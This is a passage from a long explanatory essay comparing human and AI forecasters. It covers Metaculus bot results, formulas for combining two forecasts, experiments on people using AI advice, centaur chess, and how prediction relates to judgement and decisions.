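Part of the numeric lead could also come from how the two sides enter their forecasts. People draw a curve on a screen, while bots submit a list of numbers that can describe a distribution of any shape. For example, one question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, which has to be a whole number. A bot could put all its probability on whole numbers and score better than a person who expected the same deliveries but whose curve also covered the values in between. Metaculus changes the format of these questions when it notices the problem. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's permitted range, which spares the bots some of their worst scores. The screen already prevents people from entering such forecasts.

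### Individual Pros and individual bots

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and the bots individually on the shared questions, using the peer score. The peer score works like the head-to-head score but compares each forecaster with all the others, so a score of zero is average.

In mid-2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine did, and the tenth finished just behind two bots. By summer, only four Pros finished above every bot, according to Wilson, and bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in spring. The best bots evidently now ranked among the Pros, although the gap between the two teams hardly changed from spring to summer.

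These rankings go by total points, so a bot that misses questions drops down the list. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, better than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. That penalty is fair if a client needs an answer to every question, but less fair as a measure of how good the answers were. However, over 71 questions, the bot's high average could also have been luck.

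Nine Pros beat every bot in a season when the Pro and bot teams were nearly level, possibly because the Pros had already read one another's forecasts. Each Pro's forecast therefore drew on some of what the other nine knew, which would leave less to gain from combining the forecasts. The bots worked separately, so a bot team could gain more. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

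### What made some bots better

Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots with the same instructions but different language models, so it can change one thing at a time. In spring it ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned for longer before answering did better in all eight pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 peer points with longer reasoning and 4.6 without. If longer reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, it would win all eight by chance once in 256 tries. The actual probability is somewhat higher, because all the pairs answered the same questions and one unusual result could have affected several of them.

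The evidence was mixed a year earlier, in mid-2025. Longer reasoning helped OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, but OpenAI's o3 did worse with it. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the spring result may not hold for current models either.

The system built around the model has become more important. Metaculus's best simple bot won the tournament of early 2025 and came second of 96 in the next one, but fell to 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best of the more elaborate bots beat a simple bot running on the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 peer points per question.

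Much of the extra work seems to go into research. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring, runs several searches at once and takes screenshots of the web pages where the answer will appear, according to its developer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 called a language model about 28 times per question, and the other bots 7 times. The 15 best bots spent about $1.40 on each question. That is far less than ten professionals would cost, even if they spent only a small part of their three days working.

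Which search service a bot uses doesn't seem to matter. In spring, Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model and different search arrangements, and most of the differences between their results were small enough to be noise. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compares developers' survey answers about their bots with those bots' spring results. Four of the 33 features tested seemed to matter, but one or two would be expected to by chance, and none of the four held up after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4, one of the newest models at the time, had the strongest link to results.

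Reliability also matters a good deal. Nostreambot, the best open-source bot of the spring season, lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake about units and about 150 points by missing ten questions. Other developers found that their bots had treated an open question as already settled and answered with near certainty.

Much of the order among the leading bots is due to luck. The ten best in spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 peer points, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so none was clearly better than the others. Hobbyists built seven of the ten. Cassi's system, the best AI entry on ForecastBench in July, came sixth among the bots over the whole spring season but did not make the team of ten.

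### Bigger teams of bots

Combining forecasts usually helps, but adding more bots soon stopped improving the score. In spring, the team of four scored best, though its lead over the other teams of two to ten was too small to be meaningful. Beyond ten bots, scores got worse and levelled off at around 50.

In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored much lower, at −12.08. By the measure used in the earlier table, a score of −12.08 is like giving 71% to what happened when the Pros gave it 80%. The ten best bots had scored about the same in 2024.

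The cause is mostly the poor quality of the additional bots. The median of 274 bots is close to the forecast of a typical bot, and many bots in these tournaments are mediocre at best. In spring, more than a third of the field were Metaculus's own simple bots, some of them running on old models that Metaculus includes for comparison. Bots that use similar models and read the same news also tend to make the same mistakes, which taking the median can't remove.

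However, ranking bots by overall score may not be the best way to choose a team. Metaculus suggests that a bot with a poor average could still be very good on one kind of question, so a team might gain from including it. Nobody has yet tested this in the tournament.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with new questions each week and $5,000 in prizes in the autumn 2026 season. Astral Codex Ten reported that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

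The bots did better in the summer Cup. On 20 August, eight days before the next Cup opened, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. Ben Shindel, a human forecaster who had also made the top ten in spring, was second with 621. De Neufville counted five bots in the top ten then. Part-way through the season, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. Alexander considers the matter settled, partly because of the Cup.

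The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest between Pros and bots. It has only about fifty questions a season and more than a thousand entrants, so whoever comes first is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Only two of the ten best people from the spring Cup were in the top ten midway through the summer one, and Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. There are also many more people than bots, so the luckiest entrant is more likely to be a person.

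Entrants also put in very different amounts of effort. One of Metaculus's simple bots, built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Most of the people it beat had not answered enough questions to collect many points.

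Preseen's bot won outright in another Metaculus competition, Market Pulse, which has only financial questions. In the summer, the best guess on Astral Codex Ten was that bots were very slightly better than the best people on financial questions and very slightly worse on everything else. That fits the bots' lead on numeric questions in the spring, but the guess is based on just as few results.

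## When a human and a machine together beat either alone

By the summer of 2026, the best human forecasters and the best bots were about equally accurate on general questions. A client with access to both could average their forecasts, or show one the other's answer and ask for a final figure. Whether either method beats a single forecaster depends largely on how often the two make the same mistakes.

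### The algebra of two forecasts

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published a method for finding the best weights for combining two forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) credits the 1969 paper with making the idea popular.

Suppose that both forecasters are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let *a* be the typical error of the better forecaster and *b* that of the weaker one, both measured as standard deviations. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is close to 1 if they nearly always miss in the same direction, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. If the weaker forecast gets a weight of *w* and the better one gets the rest, the average squared error of the combination is

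(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

Splitting the weight shrinks the first two terms, because the weights are squared. With equal weights, each forecaster's squared error counts for only a quarter. The third term adds back the error that the two have in common. The weight that makes the total smallest is

best w = (a² − rab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2rab)

The bottom of this fraction is positive unless the two forecasts are identical, so the weight is positive only if the top is, which requires *r* to be less than *a* ÷ *b*. The weaker forecaster should therefore get a positive weight only if the error correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger.

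Take a model with a typical error of 1 and a manager with a typical error of 1.25. The ratio is 0.8.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the manager | Error with the best weight | Error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 24% | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.07 |

If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the manager is clearly the worse forecaster but should still get about a third of the weight, which makes the combined forecast's error 11% smaller than the model's. At a correlation of 0.8, the manager's forecast adds nothing. A simple average beats the model only if the correlation is below about 0.58.

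When the correlation is above 0.8, the formula gives the manager's forecast a negative weight. At 0.9 the weight is −40%, so if the model forecasts 100 and the manager 110, the combined forecast is 96. The weight is negative because when the manager's forecast is too high, the model's is probably a little too high as well. In theory this still improves the forecast slightly, but it requires knowing the correlation very precisely, and few people would rely on it when placing an order.

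If the human and the machine are equally accurate, equal weights are best however correlated their errors are, and averaging reduces the error whenever that correlation is below 1. At a correlation of 0.8, it cuts the error by about 5%. Metaculus's Pros and its best bots are roughly equally accurate, so averaging their forecasts could help even if they usually err in the same direction.

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes, points out that combining forecasts can help even if their errors don't run in opposite directions, though the gain is larger if they do. Wang and colleagues note that opposite errors are rare, because forecasters mostly use overlapping information and similar methods. Language-model forecasters and people draw on much of the same news.

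With the best weight, a combination is at least as accurate as the better forecaster, since that forecaster could be given all the weight. But nobody knows the best weight in advance. It has to be estimated from past errors, and an estimate from a short record partly reflects luck, like the fitted weights in Dawes's formulas. For decades researchers have found that plain averages often beat estimated weights, a finding they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's weights as performing poorly in practice. In the fourth M competition, a simple average of several methods came third on yearly data.

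### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Someone who starts using a new AI model on a new kind of question has no record of its errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what that person can safely do with the model's forecasts.

In their model, the person knows how accurate people's forecasts are and how the AI's forecasts relate to them, because it's easy to ask an AI many questions and compare the answers. The person doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth, because outcomes arrive slowly or are expensive to observe. A scientist can ask an AI about a hundred possible experiments in an afternoon, but can't run them all. So the person assumes only that the AI's quality lies within some range and looks for a rule that helps anywhere in that range.

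Byun and Wilder propose that a person adjust their forecast by a fraction of the difference between the AI's forecast and the one they would expect from it, given their own. Suppose the person forecasts 60% and would normally expect the AI to forecast about 55%, but it forecasts 35%. The AI's forecast is 20 points lower than expected, so if the fraction is a quarter, the person lowers their own by 5 points, to 55%. The fraction has to be small enough for the adjustment to help even if the AI is as poor a forecaster as the person fears.

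Such a fraction always exists if the AI's forecasts follow the truth to at least some known degree and its errors are unrelated or negatively related to the person's. If the errors are positively related, a gain is guaranteed only when

largest possible shared error < smallest possible link between AI and truth × share of noise in the person's forecasts

The shared error and the link are both covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together. The share of noise is the proportion of the variation in the person's forecasts that is unrelated to the truth. If the link is at least 0.4 and a quarter of the variation is noise, the shared error must stay below 0.1 to guarantee a gain. If half the variation is noise, the limit is 0.2. A gain is therefore harder to guarantee for a better forecaster. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the expert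 only when the expert's forecasts were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder see this as a step towards automation, because the main reason to use the AI is then that the person is a weak forecaster.

The harm comes from the person's uncertainty about the AI's quality. If the person had known how good the AI was, almost any new information in its forecasts would have been useful. The test is also easier than the strict test for complementarity, because the combination only has to beat the person, not the AI as well.

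Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench questions, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963. Five sets of instructions meant to make the AI think differently mostly failed. Asking it to predict and correct people's mistakes raised the correlation to 0.995. Asking it to depart from people's written reasons, or to rely on limited information, left the correlation above 0.96. Only an instruction to reason as a contrarian made a large difference, lowering the correlation to 0.498. Even then, the cautious combination had an average squared error of 0.153, only slightly lower than the 0.154 for the human forecasts after recalibration.

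On yes-or-no questions, a high correlation between forecasters' errors is partly unavoidable. Suppose many events each have a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters independently say either 40% or 60% at random. Their misjudgements are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Averaging the two forecasts still removes half of the avoidable error, although this lowers the Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.255.

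The figures behind the ForecastBench result are also odd. Before recalibration, the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what always answering 50% would give, whereas the public's median forecast in the benchmark's first round scored 0.121. The AI's error was 0.451, and telling it to be contrarian more than halved this, which would be surprising if its original forecasts were sensible. The 0.963 figure is therefore a doubtful measure of how much people and language models err together on such questions, though it is plausible that they do.

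The other test used human and AI forecasts of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation was only 0.216, and the contrarian instruction turned it negative, to −0.338, which happened in only this one of the 12 pairings of instructions and task. The instruction also made the AI's own forecasts worse, raising their average squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But the gain from combining human and AI forecasts, compared with the recalibrated human forecasts, rose from about 3% to about 6%, so the AI was more useful in combination when it was less accurate. Developers normally train and rank forecasting systems on accuracy alone, but Byun and Wilder suggest training models to supply what people miss.

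### People who consult an AI

The usual way to combine a person with an AI is to show the person the AI's answer and let the person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Most were not about forecasting, and almost all predate the present kind of language model.

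The pooled results are in standard deviations, so that experiments with different measures can be compared. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. An organisation that cared only about performance would on average have done better to use whichever was better alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better performer is identified from the same scores, and part of its lead may be luck.

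The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Tasks that required choosing among fixed options showed a loss, while creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had always followed the AI. When they had to classify pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement and when to trust the AI's.

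A rough calculation supports this. If the errors were unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the time on hotel reviews and 95% on birds. Someone who always knew which one to trust would have reached those figures. The people classifying birds came close. The people judging hotel reviews did not, even though they may have had plenty to gain, because they couldn't tell which of the information they had was good.

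Explaining the AI's answer or stating how confident it was did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In over 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They drew on 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never measured the AI alone. Results were better in studies that divided the task between person and AI, though those studies may have differed in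 other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review excludes work that hasn't passed peer review, so it will lag behind the newest models.

Few experiments have tested AI assistance on forecasting itself. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, run in November 2023, when language models still forecast much worse than a human crowd. In it, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea that month. Some could consult an assistant built on GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that did not give forecasts.

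People with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the bad one had errors 28% smaller. This is surprising because the bad assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Much of the surprising result came from a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which many people seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the bad one.

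Even a bad assistant may help people who have no idea where to start, by giving them a roughly sensible number to start from or by making them think for longer. But everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether having an assistant is better than having none. The experiment also didn't test whether people improved on the AI's own forecasts. Language-model forecasters have since caught up with the best people, so improving on them is now much harder.

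*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study that compared people using AI with people alone and AI alone. Vivienne Ming recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, but its members made their own forecasts. Fourteen of the 26 teams could use one of four language models, which ranged from small open models to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ming afterwards sorted the people in these teams by how they had worked with the AI.

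| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |
| With AI: mostly took over its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| With AI: used it to confirm their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| With AI: questioned it and reasoned back and forth | 9 | 0.038 |

Of the 42 people with AI, 33 were in groups that did worse than the AI alone. All 42 together averaged a score of about 0.136, hardly better than people without AI. Those who used the AI to back up a guess did far worse than people without it. The nine who argued with it did about as well as the market and better than any of the four models, the best of which scored 0.046.

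Scores on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's point of view modestly predicted who did well with the AI, but intelligence test scores did not. The nine successful users also scored much higher than the others on curiosity and on willingness to admit they might be wrong.

These results are suggestive at best. Nine people working in teams of three may represent only a few separate conversations, and Ming grouped people by a working style they had chosen themselves. The people who mostly adopted the AI's answer should have scored about as well as the AI, but their error was nearly twice as large. The scores vary suspiciously little for forecasts on ten questions each. For people alone, the 95% confidence interval runs only from 0.144 to 0.150. And because the questions were live on Polymarket, anyone who looked up the price could have matched the market without any special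 way of using AI. Ming calls the findings preliminary and plans a larger study.

In a side experiment, another 30 people used an AI that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these, 30% argued productively with it, compared with 21% in the main study, but those who would have copied an answer did no better than people without AI. Users rated this AI one or two out of ten.

### Averaging without a final say

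The alternative is to collect the two forecasts separately and combine them with a formula, as Blattberg and Hoch did with their managers and models. *AIA Forecaster* reports a test of this kind with a language model, using 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology from spring 2025, with a forecast at five dates for each. The market price, which pools the bets of many traders, had a Brier score of 0.111, and the AI scored 0.126. The best combination gave about a third of the weight to the AI and scored 0.106, better than either.

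By Bates and Granger's formula, these figures imply an error correlation of about 0.81. This is below the ratio of the two typical errors, which was about 0.94, so giving the AI some weight helped. A plain average would have scored about 0.107, nearly as good as the fitted mix. However, the five forecasts for each market are not independent, and the confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 12% to 47%.

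Whether or not the event happens, the simple average of two probability forecasts has a Brier score equal to the mean of their two scores minus the square of half the gap between the forecasts. With forecasts of 60% and 80%, half the gap is 0.1, so the average forecast's score is 0.01 better than the mean of the two scores.

An average can therefore never do worse than choosing between the two at random. Over many questions, it beats the better forecaster if that forecaster's lead in Brier score is less than half the average squared gap between their forecasts. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the lead must be under 0.02 for the average to win. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was 0.005, so typical differences of just over ten points would be enough for an average to beat both. Nobody can check this with the existing forecasts,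 because Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions.

The same rule shows when averaging is pointless. In Ming's study, the AI's lead over people alone was 0.092, so averaging their forecasts would have beaten the AI only if those forecasts typically differed by more than 43 percentage points. Most of those people would have done best to copy the AI. Similarly, the team of all 274 bots at Metaculus had too many poor forecasters for the differences between their forecasts to compensate.

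When the person and the AI are closer in accuracy, averaging their forecasts can succeed where giving the person the AI's answer and the final say fails. Averaging only requires the person to know something the AI doesn't. A person with the final say must also be able to tell, on each question, whether that knowledge outweighs what the AI has found, and the people judging hotel reviews could not. An average also always lies between the two forecasts, whereas a person who has seen the AI's answer can end up further from the truth than either, for example by treating it as support for a hunch and becoming more certain.

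Seeing the AI's forecast first also changes what a person contributes. Someone who would have said 40% may say 60% after reading the AI's case for 70%. This improves the person's forecast if the AI is right, but the forecast now shares much of the AI's error, so averaging the two gains little. A whole crowd can pick up the same error if everyone consults the same model. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an experiment by Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate. In the 2023 assistant experiment, the direction of the effect on the crowd's median forecast depended on whether the Bitcoin question was included. Asking people to write down a forecast before they see the AI's avoids the problem.

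Averaging can also make a forecast worse when one side has decisive information. In Meehl's broken-leg example, a friend who knows about the leg might say 1%. Averaging that with the formula's 90% gives about 45%, when the friend's forecast should have replaced the formula's. A fixed weight suits typical questions, where neither side has decisive information and each has a little that the other lacks.

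Seeing another forecaster's answer can sometimes help. On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench's first round, the AI in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096. The AI evidently used the price well, whereas most people in the experiments failed to use an AI's answer well. Using a formula to combine the AI's forecast with the price again made the score slightly worse, at 0.079, because the forecast already reflected the price. The formula's fitted weights were also unreliable with so few questions.

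A market can combine human and machine forecasts without giving either a fixed weight or the final say. Chakravorti and colleagues let people trade alongside software agents on whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The agents had learned from 402 earlier repeat studies, using 41 facts about each paper, such as its statistical evidence and where it was published. The human traders could read the paper. Each person had $25 to spend per finding over 12 hours, and every purchase moved the price. People who felt sure could therefore move the forecast further by buying more, but the budget limited how far one overconfident trader could move it. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat markets with agents alone. They did worse in marketing and education, but with only five findings in each field, one or two surprises could account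 for either result.

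## How the division of work changes as machines improve

Whether a person and a machine forecast better together depends on how good each is, and machines are improving much faster than people. Chess players went through the same change over about 25 years. Their results are a useful record because every game ends in a win, loss or draw.

### Chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the idea of having people and computers play as partners instead. Kasparov tried this in June 1998, in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain (History of Information, *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*). Both players could consult a chess program during the games. Players call a person paired with a program a centaur, and a tournament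 that allows any kind of help is a freestyle tournament.

*Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, beat a grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600 in the final. Both sides had computers. The amateurs ran four chess programs on three ordinary machines, so handling the programs well seems to have mattered more than playing chess well.

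Chess computers playing alone were already close to matching teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs. Nickel, in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that a 32-processor machine with no human partner won the 2007 qualifier. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that the machine then came sixth in the final, which a human-led team won. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, describes the events of 2005 to 2008 as a win for centaurs over both the best people and the best machines.

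The evidence on move quality is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later program to evaluate equal numbers of performances by freestyle teams and by computers from those years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later program's choice of move, but their mistakes were slightly larger than the computers'.

By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counts 96 games between centaurs and programs playing alone. The centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, which gave them 56% of the points, but they had the advantage of playing White more often. With equal colours, their share would have been about 54%, and a lead that small over 96 games could well be luck. One private program running on very powerful hardware won four games against centaurs, lost four and drew 22.

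Draws then became more common in chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. Draws made up 39% of games without computers, 54% of centaur games, and 77% of games in which the programs played alone. The change went further in correspondence chess, where players can use computers and have a long time to think. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of +12. Edwards won the 32nd with +2, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now often end without a win, which Edwards attributes to the neural-network programs of the preceding two years. As late as 2017, Edwards had beaten the Russian champion with a prepared move that both people and programs had overlooked.

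The human contribution to the moves in centaur chess probably became negligible between 2014 and 2023. The evidence doesn't allow a more exact date, partly because a draw between two centaurs only shows that neither person added something the other side lacked. Humans kept the job of choosing between programs for longer, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now does that too. Shoresh trained a network to choose between a strong chess program and a program that imitates human players, and the network chose better than a chess expert.

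*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, explains that a person can become a burden to a much stronger machine because they have few chances to improve its moves and many to spoil them. People may still be useful for setting goals or handling exceptions. Weather forecasters' work has similarly shifted from producing forecasts towards explaining hazards.

### How far forecasting resembles chess

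In 2003 Kasparov still drew matches against two leading programs, so the period between rough equality and human irrelevance lasted at least a decade. If forecasting followed the same course, the near-tie of 2026 would start a period in which teams of people and machines do best. That period might be short, because language models are improving quickly.

People could remain useful for longer in forecasting than they did in chess. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can learn by playing itself, as the strong one in Shoresh's experiment did. A forecasting program can't replay a year to see how else it might have gone. Some of the evidence a forecaster needs isn't recorded anywhere, so a person who has it can improve on a machine that reasons better.

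Feedback is also much noisier in forecasting than in chess. A chess player who wrongly overrules a program can replay the position afterwards and find the mistake, but a forecaster who lowers a machine's 70% to 60% learns almost nothing from one outcome about whether the change was right. Confirming a lead as small as the Pros' in spring 2026 would take about 800 questions on Metaculus. An organisation could therefore let people overrule its AI for years after this had stopped improving the forecasts, or remove those people while they were still helping, without noticing the mistake.

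### Prediction and judgement

People need more than a forecast, even a perfect one, to decide what to do. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) divide a decision into prediction, which is estimating which outcome will occur, and judgement, which is working out what each action would be worth under each outcome. This sense of judgement is narrower than the everyday one, and it doesn't include judgemental forecasts, which are a kind of prediction.

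Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. The chance of fraud is a prediction. The bank also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer or pay a thief. If refusing an honest customer costs it £5 in goodwill and paying a thief costs £100, it should refuse any payment with more than about a 5% chance of fraud. If refusing an honest customer costs £50, the threshold rises to 33%.

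Better prediction can make judgement more valuable. Suppose a family is deciding whether to move to a country where two candidates with very different policies are equally likely to win an election. Staying home is worth 0. Under each winner, moving would be worth either +4 or −6, depending on how much the family cares about things like schools and taxes. Until they think it through, both values seem equally likely for each winner.

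| Expected value to the family | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking it through | 0 | 0 |
| After thinking it through | 1 | 2 |

Without any thought, moving is worth −1 on average, so they stay, even if they know the winner. If they think it through but have no forecast, they should go only if the move is good under both winners. The chance of that is one in four, so the expected value is a quarter of 4, or 1. With a perfect forecast, the move only has to be good under the actual winner. The chance of that is one in two, so the expected value rises to 2. The forecast doubles the value of their thinking and halves the work, since they have to consider only one winner.

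This holds only if the thinking isn't too hard. If imagining life under one winner took the family more than 2 points of effort, they would stay at home and the forecast would be useless. Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that prediction and judgement raise each other's value as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

The result doesn't guarantee work for people. The bank has to work out its costs only once, and software can then decide on millions of payments. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only people can judge, which was reasonable in 2018. A language model can now ask the family what they care about and point out what they have forgotten, although the preferences are still theirs.

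### The work around the forecast

Somebody has to decide what to ask, and Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, argues in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that good questions become more valuable as answers become easier to get. On 15 September 2001, everyone was asking whether there would be another major terrorist attack in the United States. If someone had asked a forecaster about such an attack on 1 September, the forecaster would have given a low and not very informative probability, but asking would have drawn attention to a danger that few people were considering.

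Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones before it forecasts, and software already writes half of ForecastBench's questions from templates, so Gardner's claim that AI answers only the questions people pose is no longer quite right. But both start from a subject that a person has chosen. Tournaments score answers, so their results don't show whether AI would choose important subjects. People aren't necessarily good at choosing them either. At the panel covered by Harvard Kennedy School, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from what policymakers want to know.

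The question then needs exact wording. When Scott Alexander asked about halving the rate of colds by 2040, the human superforecaster who also answered gave 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was read. The rate could, for instance, count all colds or the people who catch at least one. Astral Codex Ten suggests telling an ordinary chatbot to rewrite a vague question and check the new wording with the user before forecasting. This advice is based on experience rather than a test of how well chatbots do it. Prediction markets need stricter wording because traders profit from any gap between the written rules and the question's obvious meaning. Someone consulting an AI privately can explain what they meant, but without strict rules nobody can score the answer later.

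Facts that aren't online are a stronger reason to involve people, but not necessarily professional forecasters. Superforecasters don't owe their accuracy to inside information, and AI systems can read the same public sources faster. The client's own staff know the unrecorded facts, and an AI could ask them. A salesperson, for example, might sense that a buyer is about to leave. Forecasting tournaments can't show how much asking staff would help, because their questions are mostly about public events.

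The experiments on AI advice found that people often can't tell when to overrule it, so they may struggle to check a machine's forecasts. The volume of material makes checking harder. FutureSearch's answer about colds cited 212 sources, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need about seven hours. Alexander compared its 7% with the 8.8% from a rival system, Preseen. The similar figures were reassuring, but two systems that read the same websites may make the same mistake. A person can more usefully check whether the system understood the question and got its units right than whether 7% should be 9%. Some systems already use a second language model to review the first one's reasoning.

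Questions about the distant future remain hard for everyone. Gardner says superforecasters have proven their ability only up to a year or two ahead. Nobody will be able to score the forecast about colds until 2040, and developers can't train a model on outcomes that haven't happened. AI systems can produce long-range forecasts, but their record so far is mostly on questions that resolve soon. AI's own progress is hard to forecast even over short periods. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year.

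### Deciding

People making decisions usually want conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. The companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer these. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander in November 2026 that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that they expected a new benchmark to give a better measure within months.

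A correct conditional forecast can still mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose a party is more likely to win an election when the economy is already failing. A recession is then more likely if that party wins, even if its policies do no harm. To separate the party's effect from that of the existing conditions, a forecaster can hold other facts constant, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten such yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but requires only some extra computing for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

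The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts by AI in Freeciv, a computer game it also used to compare language models. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the effect the AI had to predict. Success in the game would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to a real economy, which lacks the game's rules.

Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the Harvard panel, wants predictions to inform officials up to the point of decision, and a person to be responsible for what follows. Her reason is accountability, so it would apply even if the forecaster were perfect. Alexander makes a similar division for private life. If a user asks whether to marry someone, an AI might estimate the chance of divorce within five years and leave the choice to the user.

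More accurate forecasts may not improve decisions much, whether people or machines make the forecasts. One of Gardner's readers objects that governments had plenty of warnings of a pandemic before Covid-19 and mocked the people who wanted to prepare. The reader also asks what anyone would do differently if the chance of an American civil war were 3.14% instead of 2.78%.

### Cost and speed

The clearest difference between people and AI systems in 2026 is the price.

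| | Cost of one forecast | Time | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
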